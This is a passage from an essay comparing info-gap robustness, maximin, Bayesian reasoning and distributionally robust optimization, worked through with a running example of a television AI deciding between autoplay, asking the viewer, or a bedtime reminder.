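In each of these cases, people can measure the quantity that matters. Engineers can measure stress, and ecologists can count owls and rhinos or look for weeds. A viewer's evening has no such measure. The television can log when the viewer went to bed, but it can't log Δ.

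The best estimates usually have some basis in data, although the quality varies widely. The latch estimates come from manufacturers' tables and the owl estimates from field surveys, while the rhino estimates come only from the study authors' judgement. In the television example, the estimate b = 0 has less support than any of these, because it is just what the Boltzmann-rational model assumes.

The people involved can also agree on a requirement, or at least argue about one in terms they all understand. Everyone agrees that a latch should not break. Agreement is harder in conservation, where Regan and colleagues ask whether the utilities should be those of the agency that pays, the conservation manager, the party in power or society as a whole, but all of them would understand a 12% chance of survival. A requirement that an evening be worth at least 0.2 has no such shared meaning.

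Finally, modelling these systems does not change them. A simulation does not alter the stiffness of polycarbonate, and a robustness curve does not alter how rhinos breed. The people in these cases are a partial exception, since poachers may move when a government creates a reserve.

Suppose a television viewer works out that late nights make the AI switch on autoplay, and starts going to bed early on some evenings to prevent it. If the share of evenings with another episode falls from 80% to 60%, the AI's estimate of Δ will fall from 1.386 to 0.405, although the viewer likes the episodes as much as before. Autoplay can also distort the estimate upward. In the Netflix experiment, people watched less with autoplay off, so an AI that leaves it on will help produce the viewing record that it then takes as evidence that the viewer wants more.

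## Two objections: disguised worst-case analysis and a local search

The researchers who studied latches, rhinos and owls assumed that robustness is worth maximising. Sniedovich, who criticised Hall and colleagues' draft, has argued since 2006 that it is not. Sniedovich claims that info-gap robustness is only a special case of Wald's maximin, and that it tests a policy only near an estimate that may be badly wrong. The first claim is a theorem, but it does little harm to the method. The second is more damaging, although the method has a partial defence.

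### Robustness as a game against Nature

Maximin treats a decision as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an imaginary opponent, Nature, then picks the worst circumstances for that decision. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, gives the example of finding envelopes of money on the doorstep and being allowed to open only one. One envelope holds 10, 20, 300 or 786 dollars, and another holds 201 or 202. Of these two, someone using maximin would choose the second, because it holds at least 201 dollars. Someone who thought the amounts listed for each envelope were equally likely would choose the first, which holds 279 dollars on average.

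Sniedovich wanted to refute a statement in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that info-gap theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". The simplest version of the proof is in Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*. Applied to the television, it describes the following game:

1. The decision-maker chooses a policy and a horizon h.
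2. Nature chooses any pull b within that horizon.
3. The decision-maker receives h if the policy's value at b is at least V, and −∞ if it is less.

Nature wants the payoff to be as low as possible. If even one pull within the horizon makes the policy unacceptable, Nature will choose that pull and the payoff will be −∞. If there is no such pull, the payoff is h whatever Nature does. Therefore,

min of the payoff over all b in U(h) = h if every b in U(h) meets the requirement, and −∞ otherwise.

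The decision-maker's best response is the largest h that avoids −∞, which is the definition of robustness:

max over h of (min of the payoff over all b in U(h)) = robustness of the policy at V.

For example, let V = 0.2. A decision-maker who chooses autoplay and h = 1 receives 1, because autoplay is worth at least 0.386 for every pull within that horizon. One who chooses autoplay and h = 2 receives −∞, because Nature can choose b = 2, where autoplay is worth −0.614. The best payoff is 1.186 with autoplay and 2.386 with asking, so the decision-maker asks. Robust satisficing gives the same numbers and the same answer.

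The 2007 version of the proof assigns failure a value of 0 instead of −∞. A policy that fails even on the best estimates then has a robustness of zero, as it does under Ben-Haim's convention.

### What the theorem settles

In a list of frequently asked questions, Ben-Haim (2010) replies that identical methods would always lead to the same option, and these two do not. Suppose the designer believes that the pull is at most 2, and the viewer requires 0.6. Under maximin, the designer asks, because asking has the best worst case within that horizon. Under robust satisficing, the designer chooses autoplay, which meets the requirement up to a pull of 0.786. Ben-Haim says that very often no option can guarantee the requirement at the expected level of error, and he prefers the option that meets it over the widest range. If the aim is to limit harm, though, maximin leads to the better choice here,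 because a pull of 2 would make autoplay harmful, while asking would still do some good.

Ben-Haim's example and Sniedovich's theorem are both correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different games. In Ben-Haim's version of maximin, the horizon is fixed and the payoff is the value of the evening. In Sniedovich's game, the decision-maker chooses the horizon and the payoff is the horizon itself. Ben-Haim has shown that robust satisficing differs from one maximin rule, but it is still a maximin rule in Sniedovich's game.

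Ben-Haim concedes much of this. He agrees that analysts can often calculate robustness with algorithms written for maximin, and that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as following maximin by attributing a suitable belief about the horizon to them. If the designer in the example believed that the pull was at most 0.786, autoplay would guarantee 0.6 and asking 0.52, so maximin would choose autoplay as well. But he argues that a real designer who believes the pull could reach 2 can't switch to believing it is at most 0.786 just because that makes the guarantee acceptable.

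A better argument for keeping the methods apart is that they require different information. Ben-Haim wrote in 2012 that a planner using maximin asks how bad the worst case is, while one using info-gap analysis asks how wrong the models can be before an acceptable outcome is no longer guaranteed. Maximin is useful when someone can identify a meaningful worst case, which he doubts anyone can do for long-range climate models or for a new species entering an ecosystem. Ben-Haim and Demertzis (2015), in *Decision making in times of uncertainty*, say that the planner must specify the worst case beforehand to use maximin, and the worst tolerable outcome to use info-gap analysis. They also cite the economist Christopher Sims's objection that it is odd to base a policy on the worst case when planners know less about it than about anything else. Nobody can say how strong the pull of a television could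 possibly be, for example, though a viewer can probably say what would count as a bad evening.

Maximin still gives a valid answer without a limit on the error, but not a useful one. If b could be any number, autoplay and asking could both be arbitrarily bad, so maximin would recommend doing nothing. Ben-Haim similarly warns that a maximin analysis covering everything the laws of science allow may be uselessly cautious. With a requirement of 0.2, robust satisficing recommends asking even though nobody has set a limit on b.

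The theorem refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically different from everything before it. It also shows that info-gap analysis shares a weakness with worst-case analysis, since at each horizon it considers only the worst pull and ignores how well the policy does at the others. But the theorem doesn't show that robust satisficing is a bad rule. Sniedovich's proof covers any problem of maximising something subject to a requirement that must hold in every possible case, such as finding the lightest beam that no expected load will break. Plenty of good engineering solves problems of this kind. Sniedovich quotes the statistician Peter Huber, who concluded that any optimally robust procedure will be "a minimax procedure of some kind".

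The argument about the label has nevertheless continued. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) complains that a chapter Ben-Haim published in 2019 still disputes the theorem. The 2007 paper makes a more important claim, that info-gap analysis is flawed because it relies on a single estimate and the region around it, not because it uses maximin.

### A radius around a guess

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, identifies info-gap robustness with an older measure, the *radius of stability*. This is the size of the largest neighbourhood around a given point in which a system remains stable. According to the 2022 review, von Hoerner used the term in 1957 for a limit beyond which external forces sweep stars away, and Zlobec used it in the 1980s for how far one can strain an engineering or economic system before it starts to break down.

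Sniedovich accepts the radius of stability as a measure of how well a system withstands small disturbances. A control engineer, for example, can measure it around a machine's normal operating point. But info-gap users measure it around an estimate that they admit may be poor. A question on Ben-Haim's list describes the estimate as "sometimes a wild guess", and Ben-Haim answers that info-gap theory is useful precisely when the best models and data are highly uncertain.

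In the 2007 paper, Sniedovich proves that the greatest robustness among the available policies does not depend on how large the error could be, as long as errors slightly larger than that robustness are possible. At V = 0.4, for example, the robustness of autoplay is 0.986 and that of asking is 1.386, whether the pull could reach 2 or 200. Asking is still worth 0.277 at a pull of 2, but at a pull of 200 asking causes a harm of about 39 and autoplay one of about 199. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich calls the region that has no effect on the result a "No Man's Land". Sniedovich concludes in the 2007 paper that info-gap analysis ignores severe uncertainty instead of dealing with it.

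This result seems less strange if robustness is a measurement of the policy. The load limit of a bridge is the same whether the heaviest lorry in the country weighs 40 tonnes or 400, and drivers need to know both the limit and the weight of their lorry. Similarly, 1.386 is how much asking can tolerate, and it contains no information about the viewer. The invariance theorem doesn't make a robustness figure wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat the figure as evidence of safety.

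### A policy with a small flaw

Robustness can also give a misleading ranking. Suppose the AI could show a bedtime reminder. The reminder is worth 0.3 to the viewer at almost every pull, but if the pull is between 0.5 and 0.7, it annoys the viewer more than it helps and is worth −0.1.

At V = 0, the reminder has a robustness of only 0.5, because any larger horizon includes a pull at which it fails. Autoplay ranks above it, with a robustness of 1.386. Yet autoplay fails at every pull above 1.386, where the reminder never fails. The table shows how much of the range from zero to the largest possible pull each policy fails on.

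| Largest possible pull | Autoplay | Asking | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 65% | 15% | 5% |
| 200 | 99% | 98% | 0.1% |

If the pull could be anything up to 200, the reminder looks by far the best of the three, but info-gap analysis ranks it last. In the 2022 review, Sniedovich says that analysts facing deep uncertainty should examine the whole range of possibilities, or at least a large sample of them. This is easy with a single unknown, because an analyst who plotted the reminder's value at every pull would immediately see the flaw and how narrow it was.

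Turning such a plot into a ranking is harder. The percentages in the table are not probabilities, and they depend on the scale. One could equally well measure a pull by how often it would make an indifferent viewer watch, from 50% of evenings with no pull to nearly 100% with a pull of 200. On that scale, autoplay fails on 40% of the range, the reminder on 9% and asking on 7%. Asking now comes out slightly ahead of the reminder, although the policies have not changed. Ben-Haim similarly warns in his list of questions that carelessly treating all errors as equally likely can lead to the paradoxes that John Maynard Keynes described. A global analysis avoids the blind spot of info-gap analysis, but anyone who wants a single winner from it has to decide how much weight to give each part of the range.

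### Moving the estimate

If the estimate is poor, another analyst might reasonably have started from a different one. This would change the robustness of every policy:

| Estimate of b | Autoplay at V = 0 | Asking at V = 0 | Reminder at V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 3.386 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.386 | 2.386 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.386 | 2.3 |

An analyst who starts from b = 0 ranks the reminder last, and one who starts from b = 3 ranks it first. Ben-Haim accepts that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision. He replies that the purpose of the analysis is to find out how wrong the guess can be, so it doesn't assume the guess is correct.

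Sniedovich's own example is an investor who divides one unit of money between two assets and needs to end up with at least 10. The investor estimates that a unit of the first asset will be worth 16 and a unit of the second 14. If d is the share of the money in the first asset, and the size of an error is the straight-line distance between the true pair of values and the estimated pair, the robustness is

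(16d + 14(1 − d) − 10) / √(d² + (1 − d)²).

The robustness is greatest at a share of d = 0.6, where it equals 7.21. If the estimates are 20 and 20 instead of 16 and 14, the best share is 0.5 and the robustness is 14.14. Sniedovich asks why an investor who knows so little should prefer the portfolio based on 16 and 14 to the one based on 20 and 20.

With these two pairs of estimates, choosing the wrong split lowers robustness by only about 2% from the best available. An equal split has a robustness of 7.07 under the lower estimates, and a 60:40 split has 13.87 under the higher ones. Larger errors in the estimates matter more. Sniedovich also considers estimates that add up to 30, where the best share in the first asset rises from 0 to 1 as its estimated value rises from 10 to 20. An investor who swapped the values 10 and 20 would put everything into the asset that only just meets the requirement.

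### Whether a large robustness is still local

Ben-Haim has two replies to the charge that info-gap analysis is local. One is that the sets in an info-gap model usually expand without limit, so the analysis is not confined to the area around the estimate. This doesn't answer the objection, because the calculation stops at the first failure. For example, the reminder works well at a pull of 100, but that doesn't affect its robustness.

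His other reply, from 2012, is better. He says that an analyst can be confident only near the estimate if the robustness is small, but over a wide range of errors if it is large. The analyst has to judge which is the case. At V = 0, asking is acceptable at every pull up to 3.386. A pull of 3.386 would make an indifferent viewer watch on 97% of evenings. If the analyst finds any stronger pull implausible, the guarantee covers every plausible case, even if b = 0 was a poor estimate.

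Sniedovich argues in the 2007 paper that info-gap analysis "cannot have it both ways", because the region around an estimate suffices only if the estimate is good, in which case the uncertainty isn't severe. He overlooks the possibility that an analyst has a poor estimate but is still sure that its error is below some large figure. Someone who is bad at guessing people's weight can still be sure that a lift with a capacity of one tonne will hold the next person who steps in, without knowing the weight of the heaviest person alive. Likewise, the analyst only has to judge whether the largest possible pull is below 3.386, whereas maximin with a fixed horizon requires naming that largest pull.

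Ben-Haim's reply doesn't help when the robustness is modest. An analyst who can't rule out a pull of 2 has no reason to be confident in autoplay, which tolerates a pull of up to 1.386, or in the reminder, which tolerates up to 0.5. The rule still ranks autoplay above the reminder, but by Ben-Haim's own standard the analyst should give that ranking little weight.

The ecologist Mark Burgman, who worked on the rhino study with Regan, offered a more modest defence. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (Sniedovich, 2008) presents his argument with a rebuttal. Burgman says that managers at some point have to commit to a plan, such as building a fence instead of moving a population, and then want to know how far the truth can depart from their estimate before that plan fails. Sniedovich replies that conservation researchers use info-gap analysis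 to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, not to check plans that managers have already chosen. That is true of the rhino study, but Burgman's proposal is a sounder use of the method. The smallest error that would make a plan fail is worth knowing whatever happens at larger errors, and the objection about the reminder applies only when someone uses that error to compare plans.

Burgman and Regan defended the method again in 2014, in a letter to an ecology journal. In *Response to Burgman and Regan*, Sniedovich (2014) answered that info-gap theory could not fill a gap that maximin and the radius of stability had filled decades earlier, and called it a "voodoo decision theory". His historical point is fair, but it gives managers no reason to stop using a radius of stability for the purpose Burgman described.

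### How fast each error grows

When there is more than one unknown, an info-gap model also needs a rule for how fast each error grows with the horizon. Suppose policy X fails if the error in the viewer's pull exceeds 1. Policy Y, which turns the television off at a fixed hour, fails if the error in the viewer's need for sleep exceeds 2 hours. At horizon h, the model allows an error of up to h in the pull and up to w × h hours in the need for sleep. Policy X then has a robustness of 1, and policy Y has a robustness of 2/w.

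| Growth rate w | Robustness of X | Robustness of Y | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Y |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | X |

The viewer and the policies are the same in every row, so the analyst's choice of w alone determines which policy wins. The choice can even be accidental. If the analyst measures sleep in minutes and lets both numbers grow at the same rate, the robustness of Y becomes 120.

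Ben-Haim and Demertzis have to choose such rates in their example of a bank that is unsure how likely its borrowers are to default. They attach a margin to each estimated probability, such as 0.02 plus or minus 0.07, and let the error grow in proportion to the margin. They introduce the margin as an assessment of the estimate's accuracy, but then call it "nothing more than a metric for describing distances from the estimate", with no implication about likelihood. If the margin is only a metric, the bank's ranking of its loan portfolios may depend on an arbitrary choice. The ranking makes more sense if the margin reflects how far the bank trusts each estimate, but then the bank has judged which errors are more plausible.

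Evidence can sometimes settle the rates, as manufacturers' data largely did for the latch, but there is no evidence for the television's pull. An analyst could report both limits, 1 for the pull and 2 hours for sleep, and leave out the single ranking. The viewer may well have an opinion about which limit is more likely to be exceeded.

### Plausibility by the back door

The most thorough criticism by anyone other than Sniedovich is *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013), a review of how ecologists use the method. It raises four concerns: results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis is local, the scaling of errors is arbitrary, and users introduce judgments of plausibility ad hoc. Hayes and colleagues advise ecologists not to use info-gap analysis by default under severe uncertainty, however they define "severe".

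Their concern about plausibility applies to Ben-Haim's defence of large robustness. Info-gap theory assumes that nobody can say how large the error is likely to be. Yet a user calculates that asking tolerates a pull of 3.386, and declares asking safe because a stronger pull is implausible. In a passage that Sniedovich reproduces, Hayes and colleagues call this reasoning incompatible with the theory's core premise, and say that claims based on it have "no logical foundation". A user who knows which pulls are plausible could have put that knowledge into the model from the start, as a limit on b or, as a Bayesian would prefer, as rough probabilities.

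That is too harsh on the user. People can often judge whether a particular figure is excessive even if they can't supply a limit or a probability distribution, and robustness gives them a figure to judge. But they may dismiss as implausible any error that their favourite policy can't tolerate. Before anyone calculates the policies' robustness, a designer could reduce this risk by asking several people how strong a pull they would find credible.

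Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists apply the method almost exclusively to errors in a model's parameters. They usually ignore errors in its structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. Dependence also matters in the television example. Autoplay is less robust when β may be wrong as well as b, because the worst case then combines a strong pull with very reliable choices. If viewers who feel a strong pull tend to choose erratically, that combination may never occur, and the lower robustness figure is too pessimistic.

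Hayes and colleagues say that users of the method should explain why they expect it to give insight in their particular case, not just claim that it handles severe uncertainty. There is a good explanation for autoplay and asking, because the value of each falls steadily as the pull rises. Each policy is therefore acceptable up to a certain pull and fails at every stronger one. The designer needs only that number to know where the policy fails, even though the calculation never looks beyond it. The reminder's value doesn't follow this pattern, so the designer would have to look at the whole range of pulls before ranking it.

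## When a more robust policy is also more likely to succeed

At a requirement of 0.2, asking tolerates a pull of up to 2.386, while autoplay tolerates only 1.186. Asking is also more likely to give the viewer an acceptable evening, but a more robust option is not always more likely to succeed. *The Paradox of Choice* (Ben-Haim, 2015) describes a student who wants a university with at least two great physicists. A university with five is more robust than one with four because it can lose more of them and still meet the requirement. But if all five are about to retire, the university with four is the safer choice.

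### Two rankings

The television's AI could rank its policies by robustness or by their probability of success, which is the probability that the true b gives a policy a value of at least V. It can calculate only the robustness ranking, because it has no probability distribution for b. If the two rankings always agreed, the AI could pick the policy most likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities.

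Ben-Haim calls this agreement the *proxy property*, because robustness then stands in for probability. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) gives a theorem on when it holds and two special cases. In a longer working paper, Ben-Haim concedes that the rankings need not agree, and reports that Lior Davidovitch showed in his 2009 doctoral thesis at Technion that proving agreement requires very strict conditions.

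The reason lies in each policy's *acceptable set*, the set of all errors at which it meets the requirement. For any two policies,

P(first succeeds) − P(second succeeds) = P(only the first succeeds) − P(only the second succeeds).

If one acceptable set contains the other, one of the terms on the right is zero, and the policy with the larger set is at least as likely to succeed. If each set contains errors that the other lacks, which policy is more likely to succeed depends on the probabilities of those errors. Acceptable sets need not be nested, even though the sets in an info-gap model always are.

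### When the acceptable sets are nested

At V = 0.2, autoplay and asking are each acceptable at every pull up to a limit, and asking has the higher limit. Asking therefore succeeds whenever autoplay does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any distribution of b. At V = 0.6, autoplay has the higher limit, so it is at least as likely to succeed as asking.

This is an instance of Ben-Haim's simplest special case, which requires that the outcome either always rise or always fall as a single uncertain number increases (*monotonicity*). Both policies must also have positive, finite robustness, and the AI's choice of policy must not affect the info-gap model or the true distribution.

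Ben-Haim slightly overstates the result by implying that greater robustness always means a strictly greater probability of success. But if the pull is certain to be below 1, asking and autoplay both always succeed at V = 0.2. In his 2015 lecture, he makes the safer claim that increasing robustness can't reduce the probability of success.

The condition about positive robustness matters too. At V = 1, asking and doing nothing both have zero robustness, but asking would succeed if the viewer's pull towards bed were at least 1.614, while doing nothing would never succeed.

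In the nested case, a poor estimate of b matters less than the locality objection suggests. Moving the estimate from 0 to 1 lowers the robustness of both policies by 1, so asking is still more robust by 1.2.

The distribution must not depend on the policy. This condition holds for the AI's first decision, because b is the pull in a viewing record that already exists. It may fail later, once the AI's policy has helped shape the record.

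A policy that is more likely to succeed can still be more harmful. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4, and the viewer requires a value of at least 0.6. Autoplay succeeds half the time and asking never does, so autoplay comes first in both rankings. But autoplay is worth 0.886 or −2.614 (−0.864 on average), while asking is worth 0.577 or −0.123 (0.227 on average). The theorem covers only the probability of meeting the requirement, so a designer who wants to prevent harm has to set the requirement with harm in mind.

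### Coherence

Ben-Haim's general theorem still assumes monotonicity but lets the uncertainty depend on the decision. For example, an investor's future income is a single uncertain number whose distribution depends on which assets the investor buys. The rankings by robustness and by probability of success then agree if and only if the info-gap model and the true distribution are *coherent*.

To define this, let q be the uncertain number, and suppose that higher values are worse. Let qᵢ be the highest q at which option i is acceptable, and mᵢ(h) the highest q that the info-gap model allows for option i at horizon h. The model and the distribution are coherent for two options if, for one of them (i) compared with the other (j), both of these hold:

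- P(q ≤ qᵢ, given option i) > P(q ≤ qⱼ, given option j)
- qᵢ − mᵢ(h) > qⱼ − mⱼ(h), when h is the robustness of either option

Coherence is a stronger condition than the weak "information overlap" between the two models of uncertainty that Ben-Haim describes. The first inequality means that option i is more likely to succeed. The second compares the margins that the options have left at a given horizon. At the horizon where j has just run out of margin, i must still have some, so i is more robust. The general theorem therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion that the two rankings agree, and checking coherence requires already knowing which option is more likely to succeed. The special cases are more useful because checkable features of the problem guarantee coherence in them.

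Ben-Haim asks how anyone could choose a coherent model without knowing the distribution, and suggests that coherent models may emerge through competition. A foraging animal needs a certain amount of energy to survive the night, so animals whose rough sense of uncertainty happens to be coherent will tend to outlive the others, without understanding why. Competition is less promising for a television, because nobody observes Δ and a bad model of the viewer may never be detected. A company that keeps whichever model produces the most viewing could be selecting for the wrong thing.

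The other special case covers decisions that change the distribution in a known way. Suppose a traveller has 75 minutes to reach an airport.

| | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected journey (minutes) | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation (minutes) | 5 | 20 |
| Tolerable delay (minutes) | 15 | 25 |
| Tolerable delay (standard deviations) | 3 | 1.25 |

The car is more robust when the margin is measured in minutes, but the train is more robust when it is measured in standard deviations. If both journey times are normally distributed, the train has a 99.9% chance of arriving in time and the car has an 89% chance. Ben-Haim calls this rescaling *standardization*. The traveller needs to know that the two distributions have the same shape after rescaling, but not what that shape is. They also need to know the two standard deviations, which is much more than anyone knows about the television's pull.

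### Policies that fail from different errors

Policies X and Y from the discussion of growth rates don't have nested acceptable sets, because X fails if the error in the viewer's pull exceeds 1 and Y fails if the error in the viewer's need for sleep exceeds 2 hours. If both errors grow at the same rate, X has a robustness of 1 and Y a robustness of 2. Suppose that 100 households are divided as follows:

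| Error that is too large | Households | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pull only | 10 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Sleep only | 15 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both | 5 | Fails | Fails |

X succeeds in 85 households and Y in 80, although Y is twice as robust. If the 10 and the 15 were swapped, Y would succeed in 85 and X in 80. The robustness figures are the same in both cases, so the designer can't use them to tell which case is real.

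Ben-Haim points out that several unknowns can often be combined into one. In his model of a central bank, the public's expectations about inflation and output are both uncertain, but they affect future inflation only through a single sum, which is the same whatever interest rate the bank sets. The acceptable sets for all the interest rates are therefore nested. X and Y share no such sum, because each depends on an unknown that doesn't affect the other.

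Even when there is only one unknown, the more robust policy is not always more likely to succeed. At V = 0, for example, autoplay is more robust than the bedtime reminder, but the reminder is more likely to succeed if strong pulls are common.

### Does every sensible rule hide a prior?

Probabilists have a more general objection, which is that anyone who chooses sensibly is already using probabilities, whether or not they admit it. Gelman (2009), in *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, published an email from the statistician David Fox that quotes this argument in connection with info-gap analysis. It relies on what statisticians call *complete class theorems*, which go back to Wald. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. A *Bayes rule* gives the best expected result under some *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible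 cases. The argument runs:

1. Nobody should use an inadmissible rule.
2. Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
3. So a sensible person acts as if they had a prior, and should choose it openly.

The first premise is less certain than it sounds, because in these theorems "does well" means "does well on average". Suppose one policy is worth 1 if b is above 0 and 0 otherwise, a second is worth 1 if b is 0 or below and 0 otherwise, and a third is always worth 0.4. If the viewer requires 0.4, robust satisficing picks the third. Maximizing average value would never pick it, because under any prior one of the other two is worth at least 0.5 on average. A commenter on Gelman's post, evidently Sniedovich, made the same general point, that some info-gap choices match no Bayes rule.

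The probabilist can answer that tossing a coin between the first two policies is worth 0.5 on average whatever b is, which makes the third inadmissible. That is a good reason to toss the coin if only the average matters, but a viewer who needs at least 0.4 every evening would get less than 0.4 half the time.

The second premise is true when there are finitely many possible cases. According to Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, it fails when the unknown can be any real number, as b can. Under further conditions, an admissible rule is then a limit of Bayes rules, or follows from an "improper" prior, whose total probability is infinite. They prove a version without those conditions, using priors that may include infinitely small probabilities. They also show that ordinary priors are enough if the range of possibilities is closed and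 bounded and the expected loss varies continuously. A designer who could bound b would therefore recover most of the second premise.

The step to the conclusion is weaker. In the television example, autoplay has the highest expected value if the mean of the prior for b is below 0.886, asking if it is between 0.886 and 3.386, and doing nothing if it is higher. An AI that asks acts as if the mean were in the middle range. But if the viewer raises the requirement from 0.2 to 0.6, the AI switches to autoplay, as if the mean were below 0.886, even though it has learned nothing new about the pull.

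A Bayesian who cared only about meeting the requirement could make both choices with a single prior. Because the acceptable sets are nested, the AI doesn't need to pick a particular prior. Almost any prior would lead to the same choices, as long as it put some probability between the two limits in each case.

Ben-Haim replies that describing a choice differs from recommending one. An observer can always describe a decision in terms of probabilities, he says, but a decision-maker can't follow a probabilistic strategy without having the probabilities. The theorems support him insofar as they prove that some prior fits without identifying which one to adopt.

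Fox suspected that info-gap analysis was a Bayes rule with an uninformative prior, but the reminder is a counterexample. If every pull from 0 to 200 were equally likely, the reminder would almost always be harmless and autoplay would almost always do harm, yet info-gap analysis ranks autoplay higher. Gelman saw little point in info-gap analysis, but admitted to not having tried to understand exactly what it is, and did not endorse the claim that non-Bayesian decision theory is pointless.

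### Counting cases and measuring distance

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a different worry about robustness, which could undermine their own approval-voting defence of satisficing. To say that a policy does well under *more* of the probability distributions that fit the evidence, one must measure how large a set of distributions is. That measure looks like a second-order probability, that is, a probability that a given distribution is the right one.

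The statistician Leonard Savage argued that second-order probabilities reduce to first-order ones. If a designer thinks the chance of a pull above 1 is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the designer's overall probability is 40%. Second-order probabilities are therefore awkward for a designer who sought robustness because nobody could supply a single probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer. A measure is a probability only if exactly one of the things it covers is true. Some philosophers hold that we should respond to vague evidence with equally vague beliefs, represented by a set of probability distributions. On this view, no distribution in the set is the correct one, so measuring parts of the set doesn't assign probabilities.

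They are unsure how persuasive this answer is. Planners often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one. The answer also fails when analysts count possible states of the world, which is more common, because exactly one state is the true one. The vote among ten values of b was a count of this kind. Mogensen and Thorstad cite an early paper on robustness in planning in which Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972) acknowledged that counting acceptable outcomes amounts to treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing each at 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

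Info-gap robustness is a distance, not a count, which is why the reminder ranks so low despite being acceptable at nearly every pull. The objection about counting therefore doesn't apply to the calculation. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) can make info-gap analysis sound like counting by saying that robust satisficing seeks a good enough outcome "under the widest set of circumstances".

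Explaining why a greater distance is better can require a judgement of probability. If the acceptable sets are nested, the explanation needs no probabilities. For X and Y, however, the obvious explanation relies on a rough judgement that large errors are less likely than small ones, and that an error of 2 hours in the need for sleep is less likely than an error of 1 in the pull.

Ben-Haim denies that such a judgement is necessary. He agrees that believing Y more likely to succeed would justify choosing it, but says a weaker belief could be enough, such as that Y is *probably* more likely to succeed, or that this is probably true, and so on. Since there is always a weaker belief to fall back on, no particular belief is required.

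The weaker claim that a policy is probably more likely to succeed may not justify choosing it. Suppose the designer gives a 60% probability to a distribution under which Y succeeds 51% of the time and X 49%, and a 40% probability to one under which Y succeeds 10% of the time and X 90%. Y is then probably more likely to succeed than X, but its overall chance of success is only 34.6%, compared with 65.4% for X.

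Ben-Haim also considers someone who holds none of these beliefs. He compares refusing to use robustness to John Locke's man who would not use his legs because he had no wings. He calls robust preference an "epistemic last resort", since the alternative may be paralysis and injury. That is a fair argument for an engineer who has to build something before the next earthquake. But a television that can't tell whether X or Y is better can leave both off and ask the viewer which error seems more likely.

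## Distributionally robust optimization compared with info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis assigns no probabilities to the television's pull, while a Bayesian assigns it a single distribution. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) lies between the two. It assumes that the pull follows an unknown probability distribution and guards against every distribution in a set of candidates. A major advantage of DRO is that people can often work out from data how large that set needs to be.

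### The worst distribution in a set

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the set of candidates the *ambiguity set*. DRO picks the policy with the highest value of

min over all P in the ambiguity set of (expected value of the policy under P).

Distributionally robust optimization is a maximin rule in which Nature picks a distribution instead of a single pull. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor ordering stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets include some very implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. More recent work therefore often uses all the distributions within some distance of a *reference distribution*, which usually comes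 from past data.

DRO grew out of dissatisfaction with two older methods. Stochastic programming relies on one estimated distribution, so it is subject to the *optimizer's curse*, where the option that looks best is often one whose estimate is too high. Robust optimization drops probabilities and guards against the worst value in a set. That can be overcautious, because it ignores how likely each value is.

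Distributionally robust optimization guarantees that if the true distribution is in the ambiguity set, the policy's true expected value is at least the worst-case expected value over that set. This bounds only the average, so individual outcomes can be worse.

Kuhn and colleagues support DRO's focus on the worst case with evidence that people dislike ambiguity. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown mix may have better odds. Rhesus macaques show a similar preference when they gamble for juice. This dislike of ambiguity explains why DRO appeals to decision-makers, but it doesn't show that DRO serves them well. An AI that models human error might reasonably count the dislike itself as an error.

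### Distance as average movement

To apply DRO to the television example, suppose the AI runs televisions in many homes. Every household watches another episode on 80% of evenings, but the pull differs between households. The reference distribution assigns b = 0 to every household, as the AI's human model does.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average movement that turns one into the other. Imagine shifting each home from its place in the first distribution to a place in the second. There are usually many ways to match up the places, and the distance is the average shift under the cheapest one:

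W(P, Q) = min over all ways of matching P to Q of the average |b in P − b in Q|.

The reference distribution puts every home at a pull of 0, so there is only one way to match it to the true distribution, and the distance between them is the average size of the pull. If half the homes have a pull of 1 and half have a pull of 3, the distance is 2. For a single home with a fixed pull b, the distance is |b|.

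An ambiguity set with radius ε then contains every distribution in which the average size of the pull is at most ε. Autoplay and asking both do worst when the average pull towards the episode is ε, so the worst-case value is 1.386 − ε for autoplay and 0.677 − 0.2ε for asking.

| Radius ε | Autoplay | Asking | Doing nothing | DRO picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.577 | 0 | Autoplay |
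| 0.886 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Autoplay or asking |
| 2 | −0.614 | 0.277 | 0 | Asking |
| 4 | −2.614 | −0.123 | 0 | Doing nothing |

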